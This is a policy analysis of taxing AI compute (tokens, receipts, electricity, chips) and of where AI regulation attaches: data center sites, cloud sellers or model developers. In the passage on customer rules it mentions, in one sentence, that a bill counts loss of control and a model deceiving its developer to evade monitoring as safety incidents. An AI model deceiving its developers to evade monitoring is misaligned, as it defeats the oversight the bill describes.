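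Another problem with a fixed tax per token is that tokens aren't a standard unit. Two models can split the same page into different numbers of tokens, and a developer could reduce its tax by making each token longer. Taxing the value of tokens avoids this, but requires a price. Many people pay a flat monthly fee or use a free version, so no invoice shows what their tokens are worth. The "whichever is higher" rule helps by using list prices. If a company's tokens would be worth $12 billion at those prices but its AI revenue is $10 billion, it pays tax on $12 billion. It could still lower the taxable amount to $10 billion by cutting its list prices, so the tax authority would need its own rule for valuing tokens.

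A tax on sold tokens would not cover a company's internal use, just as a receipts tax does not cover transfers within a vertically integrated company. Casar's office refers to tokens that companies sell, while the official title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) refers to "token usage". A company that runs its own model to write its own software uses tokens but sells none. Training a new model doesn't involve sales either, so a tax on sold tokens could miss much of the computing in the developer's two halls.

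Resale can cause the opposite error, counting the same revenue twice. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 for tokens from another firm's model, and the cloud company passes $80 to the model's developer. If both firms owe tax on their sales, the tax base is $180 for $100 of service. The government could avoid this by taxing only the sale to the final customer or by giving the cloud company credit for tax the developer has paid. Either way, sellers would need to know which of their customers were reselling.

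The sales records won't cover the bank's use of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, if the bank runs it on the servers in its own hall, because nobody sells it any tokens. Under Casar's bill, the bank would owe the tax itself, but only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. The bank would have to count its own tokens, and an auditor would have to decide whether it would otherwise have employed more people. That would be much harder to judge for a bank that had never hired the extra clerks than for one that had laid clerks off.

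## Who bears the tax and what each version distorts

A government can collect a tax on computing from the operator or the customer, but the firm that pays the tax may not be the one that bears its cost. If prices can adjust and both versions tax the same thing at the same rate, the operator and customer divide the cost the same way whichever of them pays the government.

### Why the name on the bill may not matter

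Suppose operators rent out computing capacity by the hour. At a price of P dollars per H100e-hour, customers want to rent 160 − 30P thousand H100e, and operators offer 80 + 10P thousand. Without a tax, the two amounts match at a price of $2.00, with 100,000 H100e rented.

The government then taxes each H100e-hour at $0.20. If operators keep P, customers must pay P + 0.20, so the market balances when

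160 − 30(P + 0.20) = 80 + 10P.

The solution is P = $1.85. Operators keep 15 cents less than before, customers pay $2.05, and rentals fall to 98,500 H100e. These figures are the same whichever side sends in the tax. If operators owe it, they invoice $2.05 and send 20 cents to the government, and if customers owe it, operators invoice $1.85 and customers send the 20 cents.

With straight-line supply and demand, the general rule is

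customers' share of the tax = d ÷ (b + d),

where b is how much less customers rent when the price rises by a dollar and d is how much more operators offer. Here it is 10 ÷ (30 + 10), or 25%.

Operators bear most of a surprise tax at first, because they can do little about chips they have already installed and d is small. Over several years, they can build less or build elsewhere, which raises d. If d rose to 90, customers would bear 15 of the 20 cents. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, warns that a compute tax would raise the cost of using AI whether operators or consumers owed it. That fits the standard result, but the increase in this market could be 5 cents or 15.

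### Where the result fails

Many data center contracts fix prices for years. If the lease fixes the power price, the landlord of the hypothetical 100 MW site would bear all $9.64 million a year of Virginia's tax until renewal. If the state had taxed the occupants instead, they would bear it, with no right to lower rent. Virginia's tax lasts two years and a large lease can last 20, so the tax could expire before the rent adjusts.

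The method of passing on the tax matters too. In the earlier two-tenant example, the site used 100 MWh and would owe $1,100 at Virginia's rate. Tenant A's share was 61 MWh, including overhead, and the tenants had reserved equal capacity:

| How the operator bills the tax | Tenant A | Tenant B |
|---|---|---|
| By energy | $671 | $429 |
| Equally, by reserved capacity | $550 | $550 |

Billing by reserved capacity also weakens the incentive to save electricity. If A's computers use 1 MWh less, the site uses 1.1 MWh less and owes $12.10 less. A keeps the whole saving if the operator bills by energy. Under the equal split, A keeps $6.05 and B gets the rest, even though B didn't cut its own use. With ten equal tenants, A would keep a tenth. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a tax passed on to customers can still correct harmful activity, because higher prices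 reduce demand. Passing on the tax works best when a customer's bill depends on its own use.

Exemptions can give two taxes with the same rate very different effects. Under Wyden's proposal, a small local operator is exempt unless it sells to a hyperscaler. Suppose such an operator earns $18 million a year from local firms, and a hyperscaler offers it a $2 million contract. If it accepted, it would owe 2% of its whole $20 million of receipts. That is $400,000, a fifth of the new contract, so it would probably refuse or ask the hyperscaler to cover most of the tax. If the hyperscaler owed 2% on its own purchases instead, the tax would be $40,000.

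Foreign trade also changes what is taxable. Suppose US operators sell $80 billion of computing to US customers and $20 billion to foreign ones, while US customers buy another $10 billion from data centers abroad. A tax on US operators applies to $100 billion in sales, and foreign customers may bear part of the tax. A tax on US customers applies to $90 billion in purchases and does not cover what foreign customers buy.

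### Electricity, chips, receipts and tokens

Taxes on different bases respond differently to the same event. Suppose an operator rents 27,500 H100s, which draw 40 MW, to an AI developer that sells tokens:

| What changes | Tax per kWh | Tax per H100e | Tax on the operator's receipts | Tax on the value of tokens sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200s replace the H100s and draw the same power | No change | Up 76% | Up if the new chips earn more | Up if token sales grow |
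| Half of the chips stand idle | Down, but by less than half | No change | No change under a take-or-pay contract | Down if sales fall |
| Token prices halve and volume stays the same | No change | No change | No change until the rental contract is renewed | Down by half |
| The developer stops selling tokens and trains a new model | Little change | No change | No change | Falls to zero |

An electricity tax rewards a firm for buying efficient chips. A tax per H100e rewards it for owning fewer chips and keeping them busy, and penalizes a more powerful replacement chip even if it uses no more electricity. A receipts tax favors firms that use their own data centers, unless the law adds something like Wyden's deemed minimum. A tax on tokens sold does not cover training, which is a defect if the aim is to slow the development of new models.

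An electricity tax also becomes lighter per unit of computing as chips improve. OpenAI's fleet needed about 1.94 kW per H100e at the end of 2023 and 1.09 kW at the end of 2025. At Virginia's $0.011 per kWh, a year of continuous use would cost

1.94 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.011 = $187 per H100e

1.09 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.011 = $105 per H100e.

(These figures exclude cooling and other overhead. At a PUE of 1.25, they would be $234 and $131.) To keep the tax at $187, the state would have to raise its rate to almost $0.02 per kWh. That increase would make sense if the tax is meant to slow AI, because otherwise the tax would weaken as AI gets cheaper. If the tax is meant to pay for the effects of electricity use, it should fall as each unit of computing needs less electricity.

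The tax is weak for that purpose anyway. An H100e rented at $1.95 per hour costs about $17,100 a year, so a $105 tax adds only 0.6%. The same tax adds 18% to the hypothetical site's energy bill. Operators can therefore complain of a large increase in power costs that their customers barely notice.

Lawmakers could also tax reserved capacity, which Faivre and Cen say would encourage more predictable demand. The invented site draws 100 MW but has contracted for 125 MW. A tax on contracted capacity would give its operator a reason to release the unused 25 MW, which a tax per kWh would not. The utility already has the figures needed for either tax. Faivre and Cen note that separating AI electricity from the rest would be much harder, for example when a search engine's results indirectly produce training data.

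### The dispute over a compute tax

Simon Johnson, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, has called taxing compute a "sensible policy lever" for slowing automation. Michel quotes him in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* and rejects nearly every step of the argument.

The first disagreement is about whether AI will replace workers or make them more productive. In an interview, *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China’s ‘over-automation’ problem* (Wong, 2026), Johnson said that by default AI will probably replace many people who do routine tasks, including white-collar workers early in their careers, though he added that it is too early to be sure. Michel, of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replies that labor's share of US net income is close to its long-run average of 69% and that new tools have mostly raised wages. This is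 good evidence against the claim that workers have already lost out, but weaker evidence about systems that can do most of a clerk's job. Michel grants that the future could be different.

Even if AI replaces workers, a tax to slow it makes sense only if firms would otherwise automate too quickly. Nathan Zorzi, an economist at Dartmouth, argues that they do, because they ignore the harm to the workers they displace. His model with a coauthor at MIT, which predates today's AI systems, implies that automation should proceed at half its current speed, according to Dartmouth's *Study* (2022). He would tax automation while those workers retrain. In the model in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), the government should start taxing AI later, when it is capable enough that cognitive workers consider switching to manual jobs.

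The existing tax code may also encourage too much automation. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the effective US tax rate at 25.5% on labor and 5% on equipment and software. Michel objects that the 5% figure mostly reflects the timing of deductions, and that workers bear payroll taxes through lower pay, so those taxes don't raise the cost of hiring. If there is a bias, Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, would rather lawmakers correct it directly than add a new tax on machines. Raghuram Rajan, an economist at the University of Chicago, also wants to remove biases against labor, but in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, he suggests doing so partly with a tax on the tokens a firm uses, starting low and rising gradually.

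Albrecht mainly objects that compute is an input to other goods, and taxing an input makes the economy produce less from the same resources. Suppose an insurer can have a batch of claims summarized with $20 of computing or $22 of a clerk's time. Without a tax, it chooses the computing. A 15% compute tax raises that cost to $23, so the insurer uses the clerk instead. The work now takes $22 of resources instead of $20, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the insurance policy would have raised money without changing how the insurer did the work.

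Johnson, though, intends the tax to keep the clerk employed. Its merit depends on whether slowing the clerk's displacement is worth the extra $2 and whether the government could help the clerk for less.

### The theorem behind the objection

Diamond and Mirrlees proved a general version of this objection in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971). If a government can tax everything consumers buy or sell, including their labor, the best tax system leaves production efficient, meaning the economy can't produce more of one good without producing less of another or using more inputs. A tax on sales between firms generally makes production inefficient, so the government should tax consumers' transactions instead.

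In their notation, the government chooses consumer prices q to maximize welfare V(q). Total demand at those prices, X(q), must be in G, the set of everything the economy can produce. The theorem is that total demand at the best prices, X(q*), lies on the edge of G.

To prove this, suppose the best policy left the economy producing less than it could. The government could then slightly lower the price of a good that people buy but never sell, such as electricity. Buyers would be better off and nobody would be worse off. Demand would change only a little, and the unused capacity would cover it, so the original policy wasn't the best one.

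Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2026), in *Optimal Intermediate Good Taxation*, reach the same conclusion in a simpler economy where one sector makes an input and another uses it.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The government can tax every good and kind of labor at whatever rate it chooses.
- Firms take market prices as given.
- The government taxes away any pure profits.
- Production doesn't harm consumers directly, for example through pollution.

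None of these fits AI well. A few companies buy and rent out much of the world's computing capacity, some may earn large profits, and gas turbines pollute. The US also has no separate tax rate for clerks, which it would need to offset a fall in their wages. Jacquet and Lehmann allow for imperfect competition in *Generalized Production Efficiency* and show that the case for efficient production depends on this last point, whether the tax system can compensate people for changes in wages and other factor prices.

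The theorem is therefore a good reason not to tax business computing just to raise general revenue, since broader taxes can do that with less waste. It doesn't rule out a tax to protect workers whom the government can't compensate in other ways, but supporters still have to show that the tax would do so at a reasonable cost.

Albrecht goes further and suggests that the best tax on compute might be negative, that is, a subsidy, if one firm's experience with AI makes it cheaper for others. He is skeptical of his own argument because people can claim such spillovers for almost anything.

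### Taxing AI capital or AI consumption

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood accept the theorem's logic for raising revenue but don't reject every AI tax. They treat a tax on chips or data centers as a tax on capital, which discourages investment. A token tax on final consumers is a tax on consumption, and they expect consumption taxes to become more important if AI reduces the labor income that governments can tax. They would tax a person's chatbot subscription but exempt business use, such as an insurer's use of the same model to summarize claims.

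Albrecht replies that a token tax with this exemption is just a sales tax. He is right, and the exemption makes the tax nearly useless for slowing automation, because it excludes the businesses that might replace workers. Rajan's token tax is meant to protect jobs, so it has to cover those businesses.

Korinek and Lockwood discuss two cases in which taxing AI capital might make sense. One is a tax that steers firms toward tools that help workers, when other ways of redistributing income are costly. They expect this to stop working once labor has lost most of its value. The other is a much more distant economy in which AI systems own the capital and use its output for their own purposes. Their simple model gives a tax rate on that capital of

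1 − β,

where β is the weight people give to next year's consumption compared with this year's. With β = 0.96, the rate is 4% a year. That is an argument about a future economy, not about the data centers in today's bills.

The critics also doubt that a compute tax would raise much money. Michel calculates that even a 100% tax on a projected $1.4 trillion of AI spending next year wouldn't cover the federal deficit. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, add that slowing AI conflicts with raising revenue, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use also shrinks its own base. The conflict depends on the size of the tax. In the invented rental market, revenue rises with the rate until customers rent half as much as before, then starts to fall. A small tax could raise some revenue and slow AI slightly.

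### Charging for local costs at the site

The case for taxing the site is stronger when the harm is local. Someone who lives near a data center may pay more for electricity or breathe exhaust from its turbines without using its computing. Korinek and Lockwood write that taxing such harms can make the economy more efficient. Albrecht accepts the same principle, that a corrective tax should equal the damage from one more unit of the activity. Faivre and Cen recommend charging close to production when production causes the harm, which here means at the site.

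The costs a data center imposes on other customers are difficult to measure. In *It may be almost impossible to make data centers pay*, Kury (2026) gives the example of a data center 50 yards from a substation. The data center should clearly pay for the line connecting them. But if the utility also has to upgrade the substation, everyone uses the new equipment, and all customers will probably share the cost. Kury also cites a report in which the PJM market's monitor named expected data center demand as a primary reason for $23 billion in price increases for customers.

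Utilities often claim that their contracts keep these costs off other customers' bills. Martin and Peskoe (2025), in *Extracting Profits from the Public*, reviewed nearly 50 regulatory proceedings and were skeptical, partly because many of the contracts are confidential.

Large customers can also avoid some charges. Suppose a utility divides $100 million of grid costs according to each customer's use in the year's peak hour, when total demand would be 2,000 MW. A 100 MW site would owe $5 million. If it predicts the hour correctly and shuts down, it owes nothing and other customers pay the $5 million. Shutting down for that hour would save the site only $1,100 under Virginia's tax.

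A tax per kWh is therefore harder to avoid, but it doesn't match the cost well. The rate is the same at 3 a.m. as at the peak, so the site has no extra reason to cut its use when the grid is under most strain. The rate is also the same for solar power as for power from a gas turbine. A charge for peak demand would reflect the grid's costs better if it covered enough hours that a site couldn't avoid it by shutting down for one hour. A charge per ton of pollutant would better reflect the cost of the turbines' pollution.

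The tax revenue may not reach the people who bear the costs. Virginia puts up to $600 million a year into its general fund, so households with higher power bills have no particular claim on it. Faivre and Cen advise lawmakers to earmark the revenue if they want it to reach the affected communities.

### What the federal proposals might do

Lautz and colleagues at the Tax Foundation estimate that Warner's bill, which would end immediate deductions for equipment in AI data centers, would raise $29.9 billion over ten years if the size of the economy stayed the same. Allowing for lower investment reduces their estimate to $18.2 billion. They expect the bill to make the economy less than 0.05% smaller in the long run.

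The revenue depends heavily on how many data centers the bill would cover:

| Scenario | Data centers above the 20% AI threshold | Share of those exempt for a Gold or Platinum LEED rating | Revenue, economy unchanged | Revenue, smaller economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 25% | $17.5 billion | $11.1 billion |
| Central | 50% | 10% | $29.9 billion | $18.2 billion |
| High | 70% | 0% | $46.6 billion | $27.9 billion |

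Lautz and colleagues assume these shares, and they also assume that the affected investment grows by 20.5% a year through 2030. Their estimate doesn't include any benefit from lower demand on local grids.

They warn that the bill could push AI investment overseas, but their own estimate implies little harm to the overall economy. Data center construction could still fall by a much larger percentage. Wyden's staff argue that demand is strong enough to make the tax breaks unnecessary. According to Leddy, Scott Lincicome, also of Cato, agrees that data centers would be built without subsidies. That helps the staff's case less than it seems, because Michel doesn't regard immediate deductions as a subsidy.

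The Tax Foundation gives examples of the effect of Wyden's receipts tax rather than a revenue estimate. A 4% tax on receipts equals 40% of profit for a firm with a 10% margin and 200% of profit for a firm with a 2% margin.

Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, applies a 3% tax to a model data center with $220 million in revenue and a 15% profit margin:

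tax = 3% × $220 million = $6.6 million

profit before tax = 15% × $220 million = $33 million

added tax rate on profit = $6.6 million ÷ $33 million = 20%.

Existing federal, state and local taxes take between 24% of profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, and 80% in Santa Clara County, California. The new tax would raise those figures to 44% and 100%. With a 10% margin, four of the 12 places compared would have rates above 100%.

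The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the operator can't raise its prices. If every competitor owed the same tax, a price increase of about 3.1% would restore the operator's profit, as long as it lost no sales. The operator might also be able to deduct the new tax from its federal taxable income, which at the 21% rate would lower the Santa Clara figure to about 96%. Critics would be double-counting if they treated the full tax as both a loss to operators and a higher price for customers.

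Michel's calculation does show a problem with taxing receipts, because such a tax takes the largest share of profit from the least profitable firms. Democratic staff on the Senate Finance Committee write that the tax would fall most heavily on the major hyperscalers. Both could be right, since the hyperscalers could pay the most in dollars while a small firm with thin margins lost the largest share of its profit.

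### Moving the computing or relabeling it

A firm can also reduce its tax without computing less, by moving the work or calling it something else. Albrecht expects a US compute tax to push training to Canada, the Gulf states or anywhere with cheap electricity and lower taxes. Neither he nor Lautz and colleagues estimate how much would move.

A larger tax gives firms more reason to move their computing. At $105 a year on an H100e that rents for $17,100, Virginia's tax would rarely justify moving to a place where computing costs even 1% more. A 10% tax on the rent would be $1,710, a much stronger reason to move. Martin and Peskoe report that large technology companies have repeatedly told utility regulators that unfavorable rates could lead them to invest elsewhere, though companies have reason to say this whether or not they would leave.

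Wyden's staff haven't decided how to treat foreign data centers that serve the US market, but they have decided that services sold to US customers from data centers in space would be taxable. If an operator claimed that its space data center was a foreign asset, the staff would put a withholding tax on US customers' payments to it. The same tax could apply to payments to a data center in Canada, but the staff don't propose that.

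A tax on customers' tokens avoids much of this problem because it depends on where people use the model. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of token taxes, proposes that cloud companies calculate the tax and report it to the government. Taxing use would also give revenue to countries that use AI but have few data centers. The tax is harder to collect when the seller is abroad. Rajan notes that payments to foreign providers are harder to track, though he thinks governments can solve this.

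Firms can most easily relabel their work when the tax depends on what the computing is for. Albrecht argues that any definition of taxable compute will be either so narrow that firms can relabel their work to avoid it or so broad that it covers everything with a processor. Tokens are also hard to define. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes a skeptic who asks how anyone would identify a single token.

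| Base | If the computing moves abroad | A likely way to relabel it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at the site | The tax ends | Describe the site as something other than a data center |
| Chips in the country | The tax ends | Use chips just below the legal definition of an AI chip |
| US operators' receipts | The tax ends, unless the law adds a rule for foreign sites | Move part of the price into a separate contract |
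| Tokens used by domestic customers | The tax continues if the government can collect it | Charge for a finished service instead of tokens |

A firm can't avoid a flat tax on all of a data center's electricity by relabeling its AI work as something else. It can avoid the tax by relocating, which is a problem if the aim is to raise revenue. If the aim is to relieve a crowded grid, relocation is the intended result. But a move to another crowded grid only shifts the strain there, and Faivre and Cen would count the tax as a success only if the total harm fell.

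## Applying AI regulation to the site or to the customer

A tax meant to relieve a crowded grid can work without anyone knowing what a data center's computers do, but a rule about dangerous AI models can't, because a developer can copy a model or move it to another building. Both kinds of rule can cover the same site, sometimes with similar size thresholds, so it helps to establish first whether a rule is about the grid or a model.

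### Rules about the grid

Texas's *S.B. No. 6*, a 2025 grid law, covers customers that request a new or larger connection if the total load at a single site would exceed 75 MW, or a lower threshold chosen by the state's utility commission. At the 75 MW threshold, the law covers a 60 MW site that wants another 20 MW but not a firm building two separate 60 MW sites.

The customer must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that it has the right to use the land, and make a financial commitment toward the lines it needs. It must also tell the utility about backup generators that can meet at least half of the site's demand. In a grid emergency, ERCOT, which runs most of Texas's grid, can have the utility order the customer to run those generators or reduce its demand.

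None of this depends on whether the halls contain AI chips, a bank's servers or bitcoin miners, because 100 MW is the same load on the grid either way. According to a Texas Legislature committee analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the aims were to make load forecasts credible and to protect households from outages by making large loads share in the power cuts.

The duties also pass to any "successor in interest", which COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas program, explains as anyone who takes over the connection request. A new tenant normally doesn't take over the request, so the duties stay with the landlord or operator that made it. Unless its leases let it cut tenants' power, that firm could have to break either a lease or the law.

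The law looks beyond the site in one respect, by requiring a customer to disclose whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change or withdraw this one. But suppose three landowners each request 100 MW in the hope of attracting the same AI developer. Each can truthfully say it has made only one request, yet the forecast would show 300 MW for 100 MW of real demand. In this case, the grid planner would benefit from knowing the intended occupant.

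AI Now Institute's *Protect Ratepayers from Subsidizing the Costs of Data Centers* argues for rules like these because customers should pay the costs they cause. The institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, would apply them starting at 20 MW and objects to the Texas law allowing new gas generation behind the meter. Both disagreements concern the grid and pollution, and neither requires knowing who uses the chips.

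### Three places to attach a duty

Governments have tried or considered attaching AI duties to the cluster, the cloud seller and the developer.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the cluster. Any firm that acquired, developed or possessed a large one had to report its location and total computing power. The machines had to be in one data center, share a fast network and have a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At the H100's dense 8-bit speed, that is

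10²⁰ ÷ (1,979 × 10¹²) = about 50,500 H100s.

The order didn't specify a number format. At 8-bit speed, its threshold corresponds to about 73 MW of IT load with H100s but only 42 MW with B200s, and both figures double at 16-bit speed. At the hypothetical 100 MW site, the cloud company possesses the AI chips, so its report would not have had to name the developer renting them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

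The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal put the duties on cloud sellers. US cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, report when one trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking, and make sure that foreign resellers of their services checked customers. The proposal didn't require the same checks on US customers. The department hadn't finalized it when Trump revoked the 2023 order.

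*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes a larger role for cloud companies, which would secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what large customers were doing and act against violations. It argues that these companies can often tell from information they already have, without reading the customer's data, whether a job is large-scale training and how much computing it has used.

Most laws in force regulate the developer, based on the total computing used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. This applies to models offered in the EU, wherever the chips are. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and adds duties for developers with more than $500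 million in annual revenue, such as publishing a safety framework. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would also have required operators of large clusters to check their customers. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around developers' safety frameworks.

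The main bills in Congress follow the same pattern. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of," a model above 10²⁶ operations. Extra duties apply to a developer that, together with its affiliates, had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. A further tier begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Spending counts whether the firm expenses or capitalizes it, so a developer can't avoid the tiers by renting chips instead of buying them.

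The July text has two weaknesses. It would let the agency in charge raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if better methods let developers train an equally dangerous model with half the computing. It also defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a parent that controls a developer directly. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in a House committee. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, has since released a revised version.

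*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares that revision with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The SAFE AI Act would also require incident reports and leave states free to adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

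| Rule | Who has the duty | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order, cluster reports | Firm that acquires, develops or possesses the cluster | 10²⁰ operations per second in one data center | Revoked in January 2025 |
| 2024 customer-identification proposal | US cloud companies, with checks extending to foreign resellers | Foreign customers, with reports on some large training runs | Not final as of January 2025 |
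| EU AI Act | Developer | 10²⁵ training operations | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developer | 10²⁶ training operations | In force since January 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developer | 10²⁶ training operations, plus tiers for size | Bill, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Developer | Release of an advanced model | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Developer | Internal or external use of a frontier model | Discussion draft |

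SAFE comes closest to needing site data. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, require limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". If CAISI limited compute, it would need to know how much a developer used at every site.

King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* describes a separate bill from Senator Warner, the Secure AI Act, which defines a frontier model by what it can do rather than by a computing threshold. A regulator could then use electricity and chip counts to find firms that might have such a model, but not to decide which models the law covered.

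### From a training threshold to a meter reading

The invented site's AI developer has 27,500 H100s. If the chips run 80% of the time at 40% of peak speed, they perform about 1.74 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. At that rate, the developer would pass the EU threshold in under a week and California's in about 66 days. Yet the two halls have only about half the capacity that triggered a cluster report under the 2023 order, so a site can be too small for a cluster rule and still train a model that a developer rule covers.

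A submeter can set a limit on what happened. Reaching 10²⁶ operations takes at least 14 million H100e-hours at peak 8-bit speed, so the least IT electricity a run could need is

H100s: 14.0 million hours × 1.454 kW = 20,400 MWh

B200s: 14.0 million hours × 0.826 kW = 11,600 MWh.

If halls of H100s used 10,000 MWh in total, nobody trained a model above California's threshold there in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. (The minimum electricity for such training would be lower on B200s, which can use a faster 4-bit format.) A reading above the minimum is weak evidence of such training, because real training runs well below the chips' peak speed. The developer's run would use about 64,000 MWh, but so would two months of answering customers' questions at the same load.

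The purpose of a computation can matter more than its size. The 2023 order set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The developer could pass that threshold in about 96 minutes, using 64 MWh. A monthly electricity bill would not reveal this, and an hourly meter reading would show only that the data hall was busy.

### Four cases

| Case | What meters can show | What they can't show |
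|---|---|---|
| One developer trains across several sites | The load at each site | That the loads belong to one training run |
| One site serves several developers | The total, and each hall's use if it has a submeter | Which hall is training a model and which is serving users |
| A developer leaves midway through training | A change in load, if there is one | That the same training continues elsewhere |
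| A customer rents through a reseller | The same load as in a direct rental | Who the customer is |

Suppose the developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, divided equally among three sites like the hypothetical one. Each site performs 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and none is large enough to require a cluster report. A cloud company that owns all the chips can add up the run's operations, but if a different company owns the chips at each site, each sees only a third of the run. SB 53 covers the developer either way because it counts the model's total operations. Detailed power readings might show the sites speeding up and pausing together, but the sites' utilities would have little reason to compare their readings.

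In the second case, three developers each rent 27,500 H100s at one large site. Together the chips can perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second. That exceeds the 2023 order's threshold if all the chips share a fast network, but if each developer's chips are on a separate network, the site has three clusters that are each below it. A report for the whole site would state the capacity correctly but could make three modest developers look like one large one. A cloud company would know who rents which machines, and a rule for developers would apply only to those that trained a large enough model.

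Suppose a developer moves out partway through training a model. It performs 6 × 10²⁵ operations at the first site and another 6 × 10²⁵ at a second site operated by a different cloud company. The training run exceeds 10²⁶ operations in total, but neither company sees that many. A regulator that kept a running total for the first site would also add the departed developer's operations to the new occupant's, unless it restarted the count at the handover. Counting operations for each model avoids both errors.

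A move can still leave doubt about when a developer's duties begin. Under the July FRONTIER text, it is unclear whether a developer that planned a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ and stopped halfway "initiated" the training of a frontier model or never had one. The EU's notification rule is clearer because it also applies once the developer knows its model will pass the threshold.

If the developer sells the half-trained model instead, both SB 53 and the July FRONTIER text count the original training as well as the buyer's later changes. A buyer that added 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore have a model with a training total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, although it had done less than half of the training itself.

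When a user rents through a reseller, the cloud company's records may accurately list the reseller as the customer without identifying the user. The 2024 proposal tried to solve this for foreign resellers by extending the identity checks to them. If the compute passes through more than one reseller, each of them needs the same duty, and a user that rents from several resellers could still appear as a small customer in each one's records. Developer thresholds apply however many resellers are involved, but a regulator has to know that a developer exists to enforce them.

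The same difficulty arises with chip sales. Hashim and colleagues report that lawmakers at congressional hearings in early December 2026 questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the alleged diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. The executive denied knowing of any diversion. Even an accurate count of chips at delivery doesn't establish who will use them.

### The case for site rules

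Large sites are few and hard to move. The 96 that Epoch AI covers range from under 50 MW to over 1,000 MW, and 28 of them are in Texas, Ohio and Virginia. A developer could keep a training run secret but would struggle to hide a 300 MW building, because an inspector can find its substations and cooling equipment without relying on what the occupants say.

A government can also stop a computation at the site. If a developer ignored an order to halt training, the site's operator could cut the power, or the cloud company could block the developer's access. Blocking access is usually the better option, because cutting the power might also shut down other customers' computers in the same building, such as a bank's.

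Site rules become less precise when lawmakers use them to control AI itself. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a bill that would halt new AI data center projects until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. The bill would cover a site if firms used it to develop or run AI "at scale", or if its peak load exceeded 20 MW and it had high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. A new 25 MW building full of a bank's liquid-cooled servers would meet the second test without running any AI, while a developer could still rent an existing site and train any model there. This may be acceptable for slowing the growth of computing as a whole, but it is a crude way to make a particular model safer.

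### The case for customer rules

Whoever controls a model should be responsible for it. The developer chooses the training data, tests the model and decides whether to release it, and the data center's landlord can do none of this. The July FRONTIER text defines a "critical safety incident" to include stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm. Only someone with access to the model is likely to notice an incident that harms no one.

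A developer also keeps its duties when it moves to another data center. If Anthropic left Colossus 1, it would take its models with it, and the site's next user would have no reason to be held responsible for them.

The weakness of developer rules is their heavy reliance on the developer's own count of its compute. Regulators could check that count against cloud records, but a reporting rule limited to cloud sellers would miss companies that use their own chips. By Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025, the two big renters, OpenAI and Anthropic, together had only 48% of the combined computing capacity of the five developers it tracks. The other three mostly used their parent companies' chips. The reporting rule should therefore cover every large chip owner, including those that don't rent out chips.

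Customers have good reason to worry about privacy. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic and also develops competing models, so requiring SpaceX to examine Anthropic's jobs would give a rival a reason to look more closely at them. *Governing Through the Cloud* partly addresses this concern by relying on information that cloud companies largely have already. But even a list of chip-hours could reveal when a competitor was preparing a new model. A safer rule would limit the cloud company to the counts it needs for billing and have the developer report details of the work directly to the government.

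Cost is a stronger objection to checking every customer than to checking only large ones. To reach 10²⁶ operations in a year, a customer needs at least 1,600 H100e running constantly at peak speed, or about 5,000 at the invented developer's utilization. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, renting 1,600 would cost $27 million a year. A rule that applied only to rentals of at least that size would exempt nearly all cloud customers, but a customer that hid its identity could still split a large rental into several small ones. Sellers would need to combine accounts under common control and watch for customers that seemed to be working together. The EU threshold would lower the minimum to 160 H100e, or $2.7 million a year, and cover many more firms.

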